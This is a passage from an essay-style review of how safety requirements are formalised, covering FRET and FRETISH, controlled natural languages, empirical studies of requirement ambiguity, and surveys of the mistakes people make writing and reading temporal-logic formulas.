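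FRET doesn't check whether child requirements together imply their parent. The link between them only organizes the requirements, and *Plenty to FRET About* shows that this was still true in November 2026. Farrell and colleagues propose making the link a formal relation called refinement, with a proof that the detailed version permits nothing the general one forbids. This would settle whether R1.1 to R1.4 together imply R1. It would require a definition of "sensorfaults" in terms of readings, which the researchers were able to write.

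FRETISH also has no quantifiers, such as "for all" or "there exists". The engine requirements refer to "sensor S", and readers have to infer that S means each of the four sensors. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) compares the engine controller with three other projects, on a lung ventilator, an inspection rover and a robotic arm that grasps spent rocket stages. Seven of the rover's 28 requirements needed extra variables to stand in for the missing quantifiers. For the robotic arm, the team turned formal requirements into runtime monitors.

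### Plain English, controlled English or logic

The notation determines who can read a requirement and who can check it. The table below shows the two readings of "The pump must be off when the level is high" in four notations. The formulations allow the controller one moment to react. EARS is a set of sentence templates from the engine maker Rolls-Royce.

| Notation | Off for as long as the level is high | Switched off when the level becomes high |
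|---|---|---|
| Plain English | The pump must be off when the level is high. | The pump must be off when the level is high. |
| EARS | While the level is high, the controller shall keep the pump off. | When the level becomes high, the controller shall switch the pump off. |
| FRETISH | whenever high Controller shall at the next timepoint satisfy pump_off | upon high Controller shall at the next timepoint satisfy pump_off |
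| Temporal logic | always (high ⇒ next pump_off) | (high ⇒ next pump_off) and always ((not high and next high) ⇒ next next pump_off) |

Plain English has the advantage that everybody involved can read it. Controlled languages are meant to be a compromise, precise enough for a program to process and plain enough for a customer to approve. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 133 studies of them.

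Controlled languages differ in how much of a sentence's meaning they fix. EARS reserves "while" for states and "when" for events, which separates the two readings about the pump. But the rest of each sentence is free text, so a writer can still use a vague word like "appropriately". FRETISH fixes the meaning of the whole sentence, apart from what the variables stand for, so a formula can be generated from it. However, the language is stiffer, and more people have to learn it.

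The evidence that controlled languages work is limited. Darif and colleagues reviewed 133 studies and found that a quarter report no validation and another 35% offer only worked examples. Only 24% used an industrial case study, and 21 studies report that a company had adopted the method. The review also cites a comparison by Großer and colleagues, in which four of five well-known templates improved the quality of requirements, judged by 39 rules taken from standards and guidelines. But following such rules is only indirect evidence that two readers will understand a requirement the same way.

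A controlled language can be easier to misread than a formula because it looks familiar. People who haven't learned the symbols of temporal logic know they can't read it, but a reader of "If steep & engaged Autopilot shall immediately satisfy ref30" may feel sure of its meaning and be wrong about "if", as the NASA team initially were. FRET's explanations and simulator matter for this reason, and a company that circulates FRETISH sentences without them is probably taking a risk.

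Writing temporal logic directly gives the most freedom, including the references to previous values that the NASA team had to work around. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements*, avoided it in meetings because systems engineers would have to learn the details of the logic, and logicians tend to formalise too much too quickly. The formulas also quickly become long, and writing them by hand is error-prone. The FRETISH pattern for "in this mode, after this condition becomes true, always R" takes one line, while its translation takes about a dozen.

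Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, defend formal languages in a different way. They argue against the idea that AI will let natural language replace programming languages, and they offer a theorem about the length of descriptions. Let H be the average number of bits needed to single out one result, such as a program or an image, from all possible results. A formal description specifies the result completely, so it costs H plus some redundancy R, however little the user cares about the details. A natural-language description only has to convey the information the task requires, σ bits, but it pays an overhead Δ because English has to serve every subject. Natural language can therefore be shorter only if

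σ < H + R − Δ.

With made-up values of H = 1,000, R = 50 and Δ = 200, the threshold is 850 bits. A loose task with σ = 600 might take as few as 800 bits in English, compared with 1,050 in the formal language. A strict task with σ = 900 takes at least 1,100 bits in English, so the formal statement is shorter.

This supports using English for the loose parts of a task and formal notation for the strict ones, as Wagner and colleagues recommend. But we can conclude little from it about safety requirements in particular, because the theorem is about length, and a short text can still be misread. The theorem also assumes that the formal text specifies one complete result, as a program does, whereas a formal requirement usually leaves a lot open. For example, "Always (fuel below 10)" is very short, but countless different controllers satisfy it.

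Their distinction between two kinds of vagueness is more useful here. Sometimes a speaker leaves out a detail because any choice will do, and sometimes because they expect the listener to infer it. Both omissions look the same in a formula, which accepts every trace it doesn't exclude. Version 3 of AP-003c leaves the reference unspecified after the moment of entry, and the formula doesn't show whether the writers were indifferent, relied on another requirement or forgot.

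Controlled languages also let experts check each sentence pattern once for all the requirements that use it. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) checked patterns this way in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, when they extended FRET to requirements with probabilities. The extension raised the number of patterns from 160 to 560 and added the word "whenever" for conditions that hold, alongside "upon" for conditions that become true. The AP-003c team had needed an implication to express that difference.

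The researchers tested the patterns on more than 7,000 randomly generated models, comparing each formula's result with an answer computed separately. The tests revealed a mistake in one of their early formulas for requirements that apply within a mode, which imposed nothing if the mode never ended. The wrong formula looked so much like the right one that a reader could easily have missed the error. Patterns need this level of checking because a mistake in a pattern affects every requirement that uses it, rather than just one, as in a hand-written formula.

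A requirement that includes a probability can be ambiguous about what the probability applies to. One example is "With probability above 0.99, if there is an obstruction on the runway, the system detects it." If the probability covers the whole sentence and one take-off in 200 meets an obstruction, a detector that never works satisfies the requirement, because 99.5% of take-offs have nothing to detect. If the probability covers only the detection, the detector has to succeed in over 99% of take-offs with an obstruction. The researchers placed FRET's probability field after the condition to get this second meaning, so a writer who uses the field can't produce the first by accident.

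The extended FRETISH could express 313 (85%) of 370 requirements collected from earlier publications and a public benchmark. Most of the rest needed time limits or nesting that FRETISH had never supported, such as an event between 0.5 and 2 time units from now. The extended version could also express all 21 requirements that the aerospace company RTX supplied for a system that taxis, takes off and lands by itself.

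*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes translating requirements into FRETISH as a manual step in NASA's workflow, though AI models can attempt such translations. Confirming that the 21 requirements meant what RTX intended took about 30 hours of discussion over several months, even though RTX's representative knew formal logic. The published table still contains some apparent mismatches between the English and formal versions. One English requirement specifies a probability "greater than 0.99%", but its formal version uses 0.9999. Another requires detection "before 10 time units", but its formula also accepts detection at exactly 10. The discussions may have settled both points, but the formulas don't show whether they did.

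## What formalising does to the ambiguities in a document

Translators who miss the second reading of a sentence still produce a formula, and nothing about the formula looks wrong. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, discuss an example from a 1991 paper on nuclear power plant software. The pumps that fill a water tank must shut off if the level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". With two numbers and a unit in it, the sentence looks exact. But the surface of the water moves, and there are at least four ways to decide whether a moving surface has stayed above 100 metres. An engineer could compare 100 with the mean level over the last four seconds, the median, the minimum or the root mean square. (The root mean square is the square root of the average squared level, so it gives extra weight to peaks.)

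The table below applies these four interpretations to three invented waves, with one measurement per second.

| Level (metres) | Mean | Median | Root mean square | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108, 99, 108, 99, 108 | 104.4, shut off | 108, shut off | 104.5, shut off | 99, keep running |
| 99, 99, 112, 99, 98 | 101.4, shut off | 99, keep running | 101.5, shut off | 98, keep running |
| 107, 92, 101, 92, 107 | 99.8, keep running | 101, shut off | 100.03, shut off | 92, keep running |

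No two interpretations agree on all three waves. The software engineers in the example assumed the minimum without noticing that they had made a choice. This is dangerous because one trough every few seconds keeps the pumps running. If the first wave continues all day, the water reaches 108 metres every two seconds and the pumps never stop. The minimum is also the easiest of the four to write in temporal logic, as "above 100 at every moment of the last four seconds". The other three also need arithmetic.

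Kamsties and colleagues note that engineers in many other fields would have assumed the root mean square. The customer might not want any of the four interpretations. If the danger is water coming over the rim, the highest level matters most, and none of the four measures it.

This sentence would probably pass Alstom's search rules, since it has no unclear pronoun, passive verb or vague adjective. A reader has to know something about water in tanks to see the problem. Most ambiguities may be like this. In one requirements document, reviewers reported 54 ambiguities that could be found only with knowledge of the project or its subject, and only 4 that anyone could have found from the language alone.

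An ambiguity of this kind can also make it unclear whether a statement belongs in the requirement or the model. For example, the statement that the doors of a lift "never open at a floor unless the lift is stationary at that floor" could be an instruction to the programmers or a fact about a mechanical lock. On the first reading it belongs in the formal requirement R, and on the second in the model M. If the lift has no such lock, the second reading leads to a proof that assumes what the software was supposed to guarantee.

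### Seven student teams and an electronic pet

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Defect Detection Capabilities of Requirements Specification Languages*, Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues measured how often translators notice a defect and what happens to the defects they miss. Engineers had often reported that formalising a document exposes its defects, but the researchers knew of only one earlier study, and it contained no numbers.

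The translators were students at the University of Kaiserslautern and the Technical University of Munich, working in teams of two or three. Each team received nine pages about the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet, including 42 requirements for its behaviour, and spent eight weeks and at least 100 hours turning them into a model. The seven teams each used a different language, ranging from UML, a family of diagrams common in the software industry, to Focus, a mathematical method for describing distributed systems.

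The document had 57 known defects: 38 ambiguities, 13 incompletenesses and 6 conflicts. The researchers relied on even a careful first draft having plenty of defects, so they did not invent them one by one. They found them through an intensive review and the students' questions. A team that noticed a problem sent in a short report, and the document's author, acting as the customer, replied to that team alone. At the end, the researchers went through the whole list with each team and used simulation to check what its model did.

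Consider the earlier sentence "The pump must be off when the level is high", and suppose the customer wants the pump off for as long as the level is high. The ambiguity can have four fates:

- *Reported:* the team notices both readings and asks.
- *Silently resolved:* the team writes the as-long-as formula without asking, and is right.
- *Carried over:* the ambiguity survives in the model, for example as a variable called "off_when_high" that nobody defines.
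- *Transformed:* the team writes the switch-off formula, which is clear but wrong.

If a team doesn't notice that a requirement has a second reading, whether it writes the right formula depends on its background knowledge and luck.

University holidays shortened the schedule in Munich, so the teams there had no time to write reports and wait for answers, and they dealt with the customer only at the end. This created an unplanned comparison between teams with and without a customer to ask. The table shows what happened to the 38 ambiguities in six of the seven teams. The seventh, in Kaiserslautern, produced a model with too little detail to score.

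| Language | Site | Right after asking | Right without asking | Carried over | Clear but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | Kaiserslautern | 7 | 20 | 3 | 8 |
| Statecharts | Kaiserslautern | 4 | 23 | 4 | 7 |
| UML | Kaiserslautern | 5 | 23 | 3 | 7 |
| ROOM | Munich | none | 19 | 3 | 16 |
| SDL | Munich | none | 23 | 3 | 12 |
| Focus | Munich | none | 21 | 3 | 14 |

On average, the Kaiserslautern teams reported 14% of the ambiguities and 39% of the incompletenesses. They silently resolved 57% of the ambiguities and turned 20% into clear but wrong statements. For incompletenesses, the figures were 16% and 4%. The last four figures exclude the UML team, which said it had reported only the issues it couldn't solve by itself, so it may have noticed issues it didn't report. In Munich, 37% of the ambiguities became clear but wrong statements.

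An incompleteness leaves a gap in the model, whereas an ambiguous sentence doesn't, because the modeller can use either reading. If the document doesn't specify what happens when the user presses a button, for example, the modelling program may report a problem, or the simulation may have nothing to do. Missed incompletenesses therefore tended to stay in the model as incompletenesses (21% in Kaiserslautern and 31% in Munich), where someone could still find them later. Missed ambiguities mostly disappeared, because the model contained only one reading.

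When they chose a reading without asking, the SCR and Statecharts teams were right about three times in four, and the Munich teams about three times in five. In a safety document, the wrong readings would become precise formulas for incorrect behaviour, and a solver would process them the same way as correct ones.

### How much the student experiment can support

The experiment compared ambiguities with other defects and had no group that worked only in natural language, so it can't show whether formalising catches more or fewer ambiguities than careful reading does. Programmers who work directly from the English also have to choose an interpretation, and they might do worse than people who formalise it.

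The researchers also did not count new errors that the students introduced while formalising, because inspecting every model in detail would have taken too long. Even experts make such errors. The NASA team misused the word "if" in its first version of AP-003c, which it wrote in its own tool's language.

The figure of 14% may be too high, because the list of 38 contains only ambiguities that somebody noticed. If the reviewers and all the students read a sentence the same wrong way, its ambiguity isn't on the list. The figure of 39% is based only on incompletenesses that people could spot without knowing the subject, so it excludes omissions like the missing reset on the fuel pump.

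The choice of a toy probably made the students look better at guessing. The Tamagotchi was already on sale, and Kamsties and colleagues accept that its requirements were well understood. They expect wrong guesses to be more common with a more complex system. But the students had never used these languages before the course, and professionals might notice more. The number of students is unclear, as the paper gives it as 17 in one place and as 10 plus 9 in another. It also mentions six teams, while its results list seven.

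The comparison between the two sites supports keeping a customer available, but less strongly than the reported significance suggests. Every scored Kaiserslautern team got more ambiguities right than every Munich team. Kamsties and colleagues call the difference significant, although they print a p-value of 0.49543, presumably a misprint for about 0.0495. Even 0.0495 is too low, because six teams can be assigned to two sites, three to each, in 20 ways, and 2 of those separate the scores completely. Chance alone would therefore give a result this extreme one time in ten.

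The customer's answers also can't directly account for the whole difference. On average, the three scored Kaiserslautern teams got 7.3 ambiguities wrong and 5.3 right after asking. Even if they had been unable to ask and had guessed wrong on all 5.3, they would have had 12.7 wrong, still fewer than Munich's 14. The Munich teams also had less time, different supervisors and different languages, any of which could have contributed.

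Each ambiguity that a Kaiserslautern team reported and resolved correctly was one that at least one Munich team resolved correctly on its own. So all of them could be guessed, and the reading that ended up in a model depended partly on who read the sentence. This makes silent disambiguation hard for the people doing it to notice, because a wrong guess feels the same as a right one.

I would rely most on the finding that the teams asked about few of the document's ambiguities, even though they spent 100 hours or more turning it into models. The best team reported 8 of the 38.

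### Comparisons with a group working in plain English

To find out whether formalising itself helps, researchers need to compare it with a natural-language method. *Engineering Requirements with Desiree*, by Li, Horkoff and colleagues, reports three experiments that make this comparison, with master's students in Italy and China. Desiree is a notation that splits a requirement into labelled slots. For example, a requirement to back up data on weekdays has slots for who does it (the system), the object (data) and the time (weekdays). A program can translate the result into description logic, a formal language for categories and the relations between them.

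Each student improved two sets of ten requirements, one for a meeting scheduler and the other for estate agents' software. They improved the first set in plain English, using a textbook's guidelines and a list of quality criteria from an IEEE standard, and the second set with Desiree. Each set had about 45 known issues, about five of them ambiguities. In both sessions, the students could question people playing the customer.

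| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with complete results | 16 | 15 | 29 |
| Training in Desiree | 40 minutes | 2 hours | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Ambiguities found in plain English | 24% | 32% | 13% |
| Ambiguities found with Desiree | 20% | 54% | 38% |
| Time taken in plain English | 63 minutes | 74 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Time taken with Desiree | 90 minutes | 94 minutes | 97 minutes |

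In the first experiment, many students struggled with the notation and had little time left for the requirements. In the two later experiments, students had more training and found more ambiguities with Desiree than without it, a statistically significant difference both times. Each set of requirements had only about five ambiguities, so the improvement in the third experiment was roughly one more ambiguity per student. Desiree made almost no difference to the number of inconsistencies the students found.

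There are several reasons to doubt that the notation caused the improvement. The students always used Desiree second, so they had already practised looking for defects. They also spent between 27% and 56% longer on the Desiree task. The person who trained them had also designed Desiree and scored all the results.

The scoring rule is the biggest problem for our purposes. It counted an issue as "identified" if the student asked about it or removed it from the final text without asking. One requirement was to "download contact info for client", where "for client" could go with the downloading or with the information. Writing this in Desiree requires choosing one. The ambiguity then disappears whether or not the student noticed it, and the rule can count this as a success even if the customer meant the other reading. Kamsties and colleagues would have counted a wrong choice as a failure.

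Some of the improvement was real, though. Li and colleagues report that more students noticed the problem with "for client" when they used Desiree. Several students also asked whether a requirement for "multiple reporting views" meant that users should be able to open the views at the same time. But Desiree's method also includes rules for finding ambiguities, such as checking what each slot belongs to. This explicit search could explain much of the difference, and it can be done without writing anything formal.

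An industrial comparison gives some support to formal methods. *Formal and informal specifications of a secure system component* (Fitzgerald, Brookes and colleagues, 1994) followed the design of a trusted gateway, a device that controls which messages can pass between a secure computer system and a less secure one. The developers produced two specifications from the same informal document, one conventional and one partly written in the formal language VDM-SL, and logged every query about the document. Formalising led to more queries, and these tended to be about data rather than design.

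The higher number of queries is encouraging, because designers who ask about an ambiguity aren't silently choosing an interpretation. It is also consistent with the student experiment, since people who formalise could ask more questions than other designers and still miss most of the ambiguities. But the comparison has only one specification of each kind, so the people involved may explain the difference. A count of queries also doesn't show whether the final specification matched what the customer wanted.

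Some indirect evidence comes from projects in which several teams independently wrote the same program, so that a fault in one version would not bring down the whole system. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes one where teams in England, Norway and Finland programmed a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor. When the researchers ran the programs against each other, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of the faults were in only one program, and two were in two programs. The comparison exposed these faults because the teams had read the document differently, and it would have missed any wrong choice that all three had made.

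Ordinary testing seems poor at catching such faults. In another reactor experiment, 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance tests removed 84 of the other 92 faults, but only 2 of the 12 from the specification. Bishop adds that relatively formal notations reduced the faults caused by incompleteness and ambiguity, but gives no figures.

This is thin evidence for a general claim about formal languages, since it comes from 60 students scored by the designer of the notation, a single gateway and a brief remark in a review. A better experiment would give two groups the same document and the same amount of time, have one formalise it and the other rewrite it in careful English, then check both results against what the customer meant. This would modestly extend what Kamsties and colleagues did with the toy.

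### Looking for ambiguities before formalising

The best-supported practical advice is to search a document for ambiguities before translating it. In their paper on inspections, Kamsties and colleagues report that student reviewers who used a special reading technique found 18% to 25% of the ambiguities, while those who built a model from the same document found 9%. The 9% is lower than the 14% in the study of the seven teams, and they don't explain why. A team of three reviewers needed 4.5 hours in total. The comparison is a little unfair to the modellers, who had to produce a working model and look for every kind of defect, but they also had far more time with the text.

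One technique is to list the other requirements that each requirement depends on and ask exactly how they are connected. The paper applies this to a nuclear plant's safety system, which sends a signal to start emergency equipment when the pressure falls too low. An operator can block the signal with one button and cancel the block with another. Another requirement permits a "manual block" only when the pressure is below a certain threshold. This could restrict either pressing the button or the blocked state that follows.

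Suppose the operator blocks the signal while the pressure is low, and the pressure then rises to normal. If the rule covers only pressing the button, the block remains, and a leak the next day won't trigger the signal. If it covers the blocked state, the block has to end when the pressure passes the threshold, and the leak will trigger the signal. Each sentence seems clear by itself, so a reviewer has to compare them to see the problem.

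Reviewers can also borrow questions from a formal language without writing in it. UML, for instance, distinguishes an action that happens once, on entering a state, from one that continues for as long as the state lasts. A reviewer who knows this can ask which of the two "raise an alert" means. Kamsties and colleagues went through parts of UML and SCR looking for such distinctions, spending one to three days on each language. They identified 7 types of ambiguity to look for from UML and 11 from SCR. The checklist they tailored to a particular field produced the 25% result, and their general checklist produced the 18% result. A team that uses FRET could presumably draw questions from the fields of a FRETISH sentence in the same way.

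Software can help find some ambiguities. Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini, in *Language and communication problems in formalization*, ran a program called QuARS on the 39 requirements in a description of a steam boiler, a well-known exercise that researchers at a 1995 seminar had used to compare their formal methods. In the five categories where QuARS found any true ambiguities, 16 of its 38 warnings identified one. Words about time accounted for 9 of those 16, from 10 warnings.

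One requirement is that "as soon as" the water measuring unit is repaired, the program returns to degraded or normal mode. Fantechi and colleagues write out a formula for each reading, which in the notation used above would be:

- always (repaired ⇒ next (degraded or normal))
- always (repaired ⇒ eventually (degraded or normal))

The second sets no deadline. In another requirement, the program "can" adjust the water level by switching the pumps, which may be a permission or an obligation. Writing both formulas before choosing one is an easy precaution that gives the customer a definite choice, but it works only for ambiguities that somebody has already found.

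Even the best inspection technique missed three-quarters of the ambiguities. Kamsties and colleagues are not very worried, because the modelling teams interpreted 72% of them correctly. That is less reassuring for safety requirements, where a single wrong interpretation could disable an emergency signal. A later chapter on the same questions as the student experiment, *An Empirical Investigation of Requirements Specification Languages*, therefore recommends also looking explicitly for ambiguities during formalisation. Some become apparent only when a translator has to fill in a particular field or choose between two operators.

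When that happens, someone who knows the intention behind the requirement has to be available to answer. Kamsties and colleagues advise involving customers and users while the model is being built rather than afterwards. Customers are reluctant to read artificial languages, and a simulation can expose a misreading but can't show that there are none. If the customer discovers a misreading only at the end, the team may have to rebuild much of the model.

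## Mistakes people make when writing and reading temporal logic

Even when a team knows which reading of a requirement the customer wants, somebody has to write it as a formula, and other people have to read the formula and agree with it. Both steps can be hard, even though temporal logic has few operators. Two computer scientists at Brown University began to suspect this at a talk on using linear temporal logic to plan a robot's movements. The speaker made a mistake when introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although the audience knew something about the subject. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) then surveyed students and researchers over two years to find out how common such mistakes are.

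### Writing formulas and reading them

In a preliminary round, 90 students wrote questions for one another. Greenman and colleagues kept the questions that had exposed the most misunderstandings and gave them to three more groups: 57 students taking the same logic course a year later, 29 researchers who had seen the logic before, and 11 other students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most of the questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

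| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 further students |
|---|---|---|---|
| English into logic | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Logic into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

A third task, deciding whether a given trace satisfies a formula, was easier. Greenman and colleagues identified 64 misunderstandings in 513 answers from the 57 students.

People therefore made the most mistakes when translating English into formulas. This direction matters most for building a system because a verification tool will apply whatever formula its user writes. But the students' 47% error rate is probably higher than the rate for everyday formulas, since the survey deliberately used questions people tend to get wrong. Also, 18 of the answers counted as errors seem to have been correct under another reasonable reading of the English. For example, Greenman and colleagues used "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light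 is on now or later, but some students took it to mean that the light must be off first. Without those 18 answers, the rate would be about 41%. The researchers' 28% comes from only 58 answers, and their questions were worded more clearly.

### Formulas that accept the wrong traces

Many of the wrong formulas were too weak, so they accepted traces that the English rules out. The table gives three examples, the last from a later set of surveys. Each trace shows the red light at four moments, and the fourth state then repeats forever.

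| English | What people wrote | Trace it wrongly accepts | A correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next moment and on again at the one after. | red ⇒ (next (not red) and next next red) | off, on, on, on | always (red ⇒ (next (not red) and next next red)) |
| The red light is on in exactly one state. | eventually (red and next always (not red)) | on, off, on, off | (not red) until (red and next always (not red)) |
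| The red light cannot stay on for three states in a row. | always not (next next next red) | on, on, on, off | always not (red and next red and next next red) |

The formula in the first row lacks "always", so it applies only to the first moment. The light is off then, and nothing that happens later can violate the formula. Mistakes with "always", usually leaving it out, were the most common kind in all three groups. They appeared in 47 of the answers from the 57 students, 7 from the researchers and 10 from the further students.

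Suppose an engineer makes this mistake with the pump and tank, and writes "high ⇒ next pump_off" instead of "always (high ⇒ next pump_off)". The formula then applies only to the first moment, when the level isn't high because the tank in the model starts with less than 8 units of fuel. It therefore holds on every trace, and verification would succeed even for a controller that never stops the pump. In English, a writer can leave out "always" because readers assume that a safety rule keeps applying.

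An "always" inside a formula is also easy to leave out. If the pump must stay off permanently once an alarm sounds, the formula is "always (alarm ⇒ always pump_off)". Without the inner "always", the pump is allowed to start again as soon as the alarm stops.

The second row shows a mistake about "eventually", which only requires some moment to fit. The third moment of the trace fits, but the people who wrote this formula seem to have imagined a program that runs along the trace, stops the first time the red light is on, and checks that it stays off from then on. The correct formula uses "until" to keep the light off before the moment in question. Twelve of the 57 students, three of the 11 further students and two researchers in formal methods made this mistake. Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

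In the third row, the writers thought that "next next next red" covers three states, when it refers only to the state three moments later. Their formula allows the light to be on for the first three moments in a row, which the English forbids. It then keeps the light off forever, which the English doesn't require.

### Two ways to misread "until"

Many people misread "until" as weak until, so they thought that "(pump off) until (reset pressed)" doesn't require anybody to press reset. About half of the 57 students, nine of the 11 further students and two researchers made this mistake when they translated formulas into English.

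The harm this does probably depends on where the formula appears. In a requirement, the extra demand tends to get noticed, because a model checker will reject a good controller on a trace where nobody presses reset. In a model, the same formula is an assumption that an operator will press reset, and a proof could depend on it without the reader knowing.

Other readers wrongly believed that "A until B" requires A to stop when B begins. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot whose motor is always on until it reaches its destination. The formula "on until destination" also accepts a robot that arrives and keeps driving, though most people would expect the motor to stop there. To rule this out, an engineer has to write "on until ((not on) and destination)".

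Specialists can also misjudge short formulas. Greenman and colleagues describe "(always red) until (not red)", a common wrong answer in the first surveys, as unsatisfiable. By the definition in their appendix, however, any trace in which the red light is off at the first moment satisfies it, because "not red" already holds and there is no earlier moment at which "always red" would have to be true. The formula requires only that the light be off at the first moment.

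### Later surveys with better-taught students and with experts

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues repeated the exercise with new groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. The British students were taking a course on temporal logic and its uses in planning. The experts were attending a symposium on the subject, or were probably colleagues of attendees. The American students were taking a course on embedded systems and answered their first questionnaire after reading a textbook, but before any lecture on the logic.

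| Group | Wrong when judging traces | Wrong when describing formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 British students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 British students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 experts | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 American students, before the lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 American students, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

Writing was again the hardest task for every group. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the second American questionnaire was harder than the first, and the British students and the experts answered questions about finite as well as infinite traces. Only 11 of the experts said they knew the finite-trace version of the logic well, and some rushed to finish in the 15 minutes the symposium allowed.

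People also make mistakes specific to finite traces. The first correct formula in the earlier table requires a red light to go off and come on again. Over infinite traces, it describes a blinking light. A finite trace can satisfy it only if the light never comes on, because each time the light is on, it must be on again two moments later, and the trace eventually ends. Seven respondents described the formula without noticing this.

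The experts also made the "exactly once" mistake, this time on infinite traces as well as finite ones. It appeared in eight of their answers, which means four experts, since people who made it did so for both kinds of trace. Each expert received two of the five writing questions at random, so only about ten would have seen this one, and roughly four in ten of them got it wrong.

The British students of 2023 also took the original questionnaire on infinite traces and got 92% of it right, compared with roughly three-quarters for the 57 students in the first study. A course that uses the logic throughout may prevent many of these errors, though differences between the students could also explain the gap.

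### Judging whether a specification is good enough

A reviewer has to translate a formula and also decide whether everything it permits is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this second task with 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods. They used signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic that can also express numerical limits and deadlines, such as "eventually, within 20 steps".

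Each participant saw 30 examples of a capture-the-flag game on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into a red player, and the red players never moved. A specification restricted the plans that the blue team could follow. Participants chose one of three answers:

- *Valid:* every plan that meets the specification wins.
- *Invalid, no plan:* no plan can meet the specification.
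- *Invalid, possible loss:* at least one plan that meets the specification loses.

Participants scored 45% on average, or 13.6 out of 30. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33%, so they had understood something. However, half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The participants did lean towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. In a safety review, the second group is more important to get right, because the reviewer's main task is to find the dangerous plans that a specification permits. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

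They also reanalysed the trace-judging answers from the first study by Greenman and colleagues and found a similar leaning towards acceptance. However, misreading "until" as weak until could produce much of this pattern without any general bias. This misreading makes people accept traces that they should reject, and it accounts for 9 of the 14 misunderstandings identified in the trace answers from the 11 further students.

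Siu and colleagues showed each specification in one of three formats: the raw formula, indented text with the symbols translated into English, or a decision tree. The format did not significantly affect accuracy, although participants preferred the text. So unfamiliar symbols can't be the only difficulty, and people still have to work out what a combination of conditions allows.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was modest, at 0.28. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong, while those who were less familiar were slightly less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. An organisation would naturally ask specialists like these 13 to approve its formulas, but it could learn little from their confidence about whether a particular judgement was right.

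The same paper reviewed 25 publications from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable by humans. None of them had tested this on anybody except its own authors.

### Asking people to show their work

Producing examples should help people check a specification, because a single losing plan is enough to reject it. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tried this in a simpler game where the only answers were "valid" and "invalid". Participants in two of the three groups had to draw three winning paths that met the specification before answering "valid", or one losing path that met it before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program rejected any path that broke the specification.

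| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Random guessing would score 50%. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant, although drawing paths took about twice as long. The experiment lasted only one session, and each group had just 13 to 15 people after the researchers excluded those who had given up, few enough that it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

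The drawings help explain why the exercise did so little. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to meet. But people who wrongly accepted an invalid specification tended to have drawn paths that did meet it. They had found three winning paths and concluded that every path that met the specification would win. One participant had a better method, which was to imagine the robot trying to get caught and ask whether the specification would stop it.

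Hurley and colleagues did not reproduce two of the earlier results. Their participants were not significantly worse at judging invalid specifications than valid ones, and familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference. The finding of low accuracy has therefore held up better than the explanation that people are biased towards accepting specifications.

A program could have solved these puzzles, because winning is exactly defined in both games. The experiments use the game as a stand-in for an intention that nobody has written down formally, which is when a human reviewer is needed. A real reviewer would know the system better than these participants knew the game, but would also face longer specifications and less clear aims.

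### Earlier studies of the Z notation

Researchers had asked similar questions about Z, a formal language that describes a system's data and operations using sets and logic. Siu and colleagues summarise two lines of this work, which seem to disagree. In one, from the 1990s, Rick Vinter and colleagues tested computer scientists trained in Z and found that they often used the shortcuts people use in ordinary conversation. For example, they treated a case as relevant to a rule because it used the same words, even if the rule didn't apply. They were also more likely to reason informally when a specification referred to real-world things. Years of experience predicted accuracy best. Short courses helped people to read the notation but not to interpret it correctly.

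In 2014, Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer reported more encouraging results from students taking a course on specification and verification. The students were right 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about operations with something missing.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. Bollin's students did best at recognising symbols, which a short course can teach, and worst at noticing an omission, which requires thinking about what a specification fails to rule out. They were also in the middle of a course on the subject, and Vinter's work suggests that such a course is a poor predictor of how well people later reason with the notation.

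### Why these rates don't show that English is safer

These studies don't show that engineers should keep their requirements in English, because none of them gave the same people an English requirement and its formula and asked them to judge the same traces. The text format in the capture-the-flag experiment came closest, but it was a literal rendering of the formula, not a requirement anybody would write. English requirements have problems too, as the disagreements over the cancelled Dutch project's requirements show. Hurley and colleagues chose not to offer an English version, partly because Vinter had found that readers of natural-language specifications replaced logical reasoning with conversational shortcuts.

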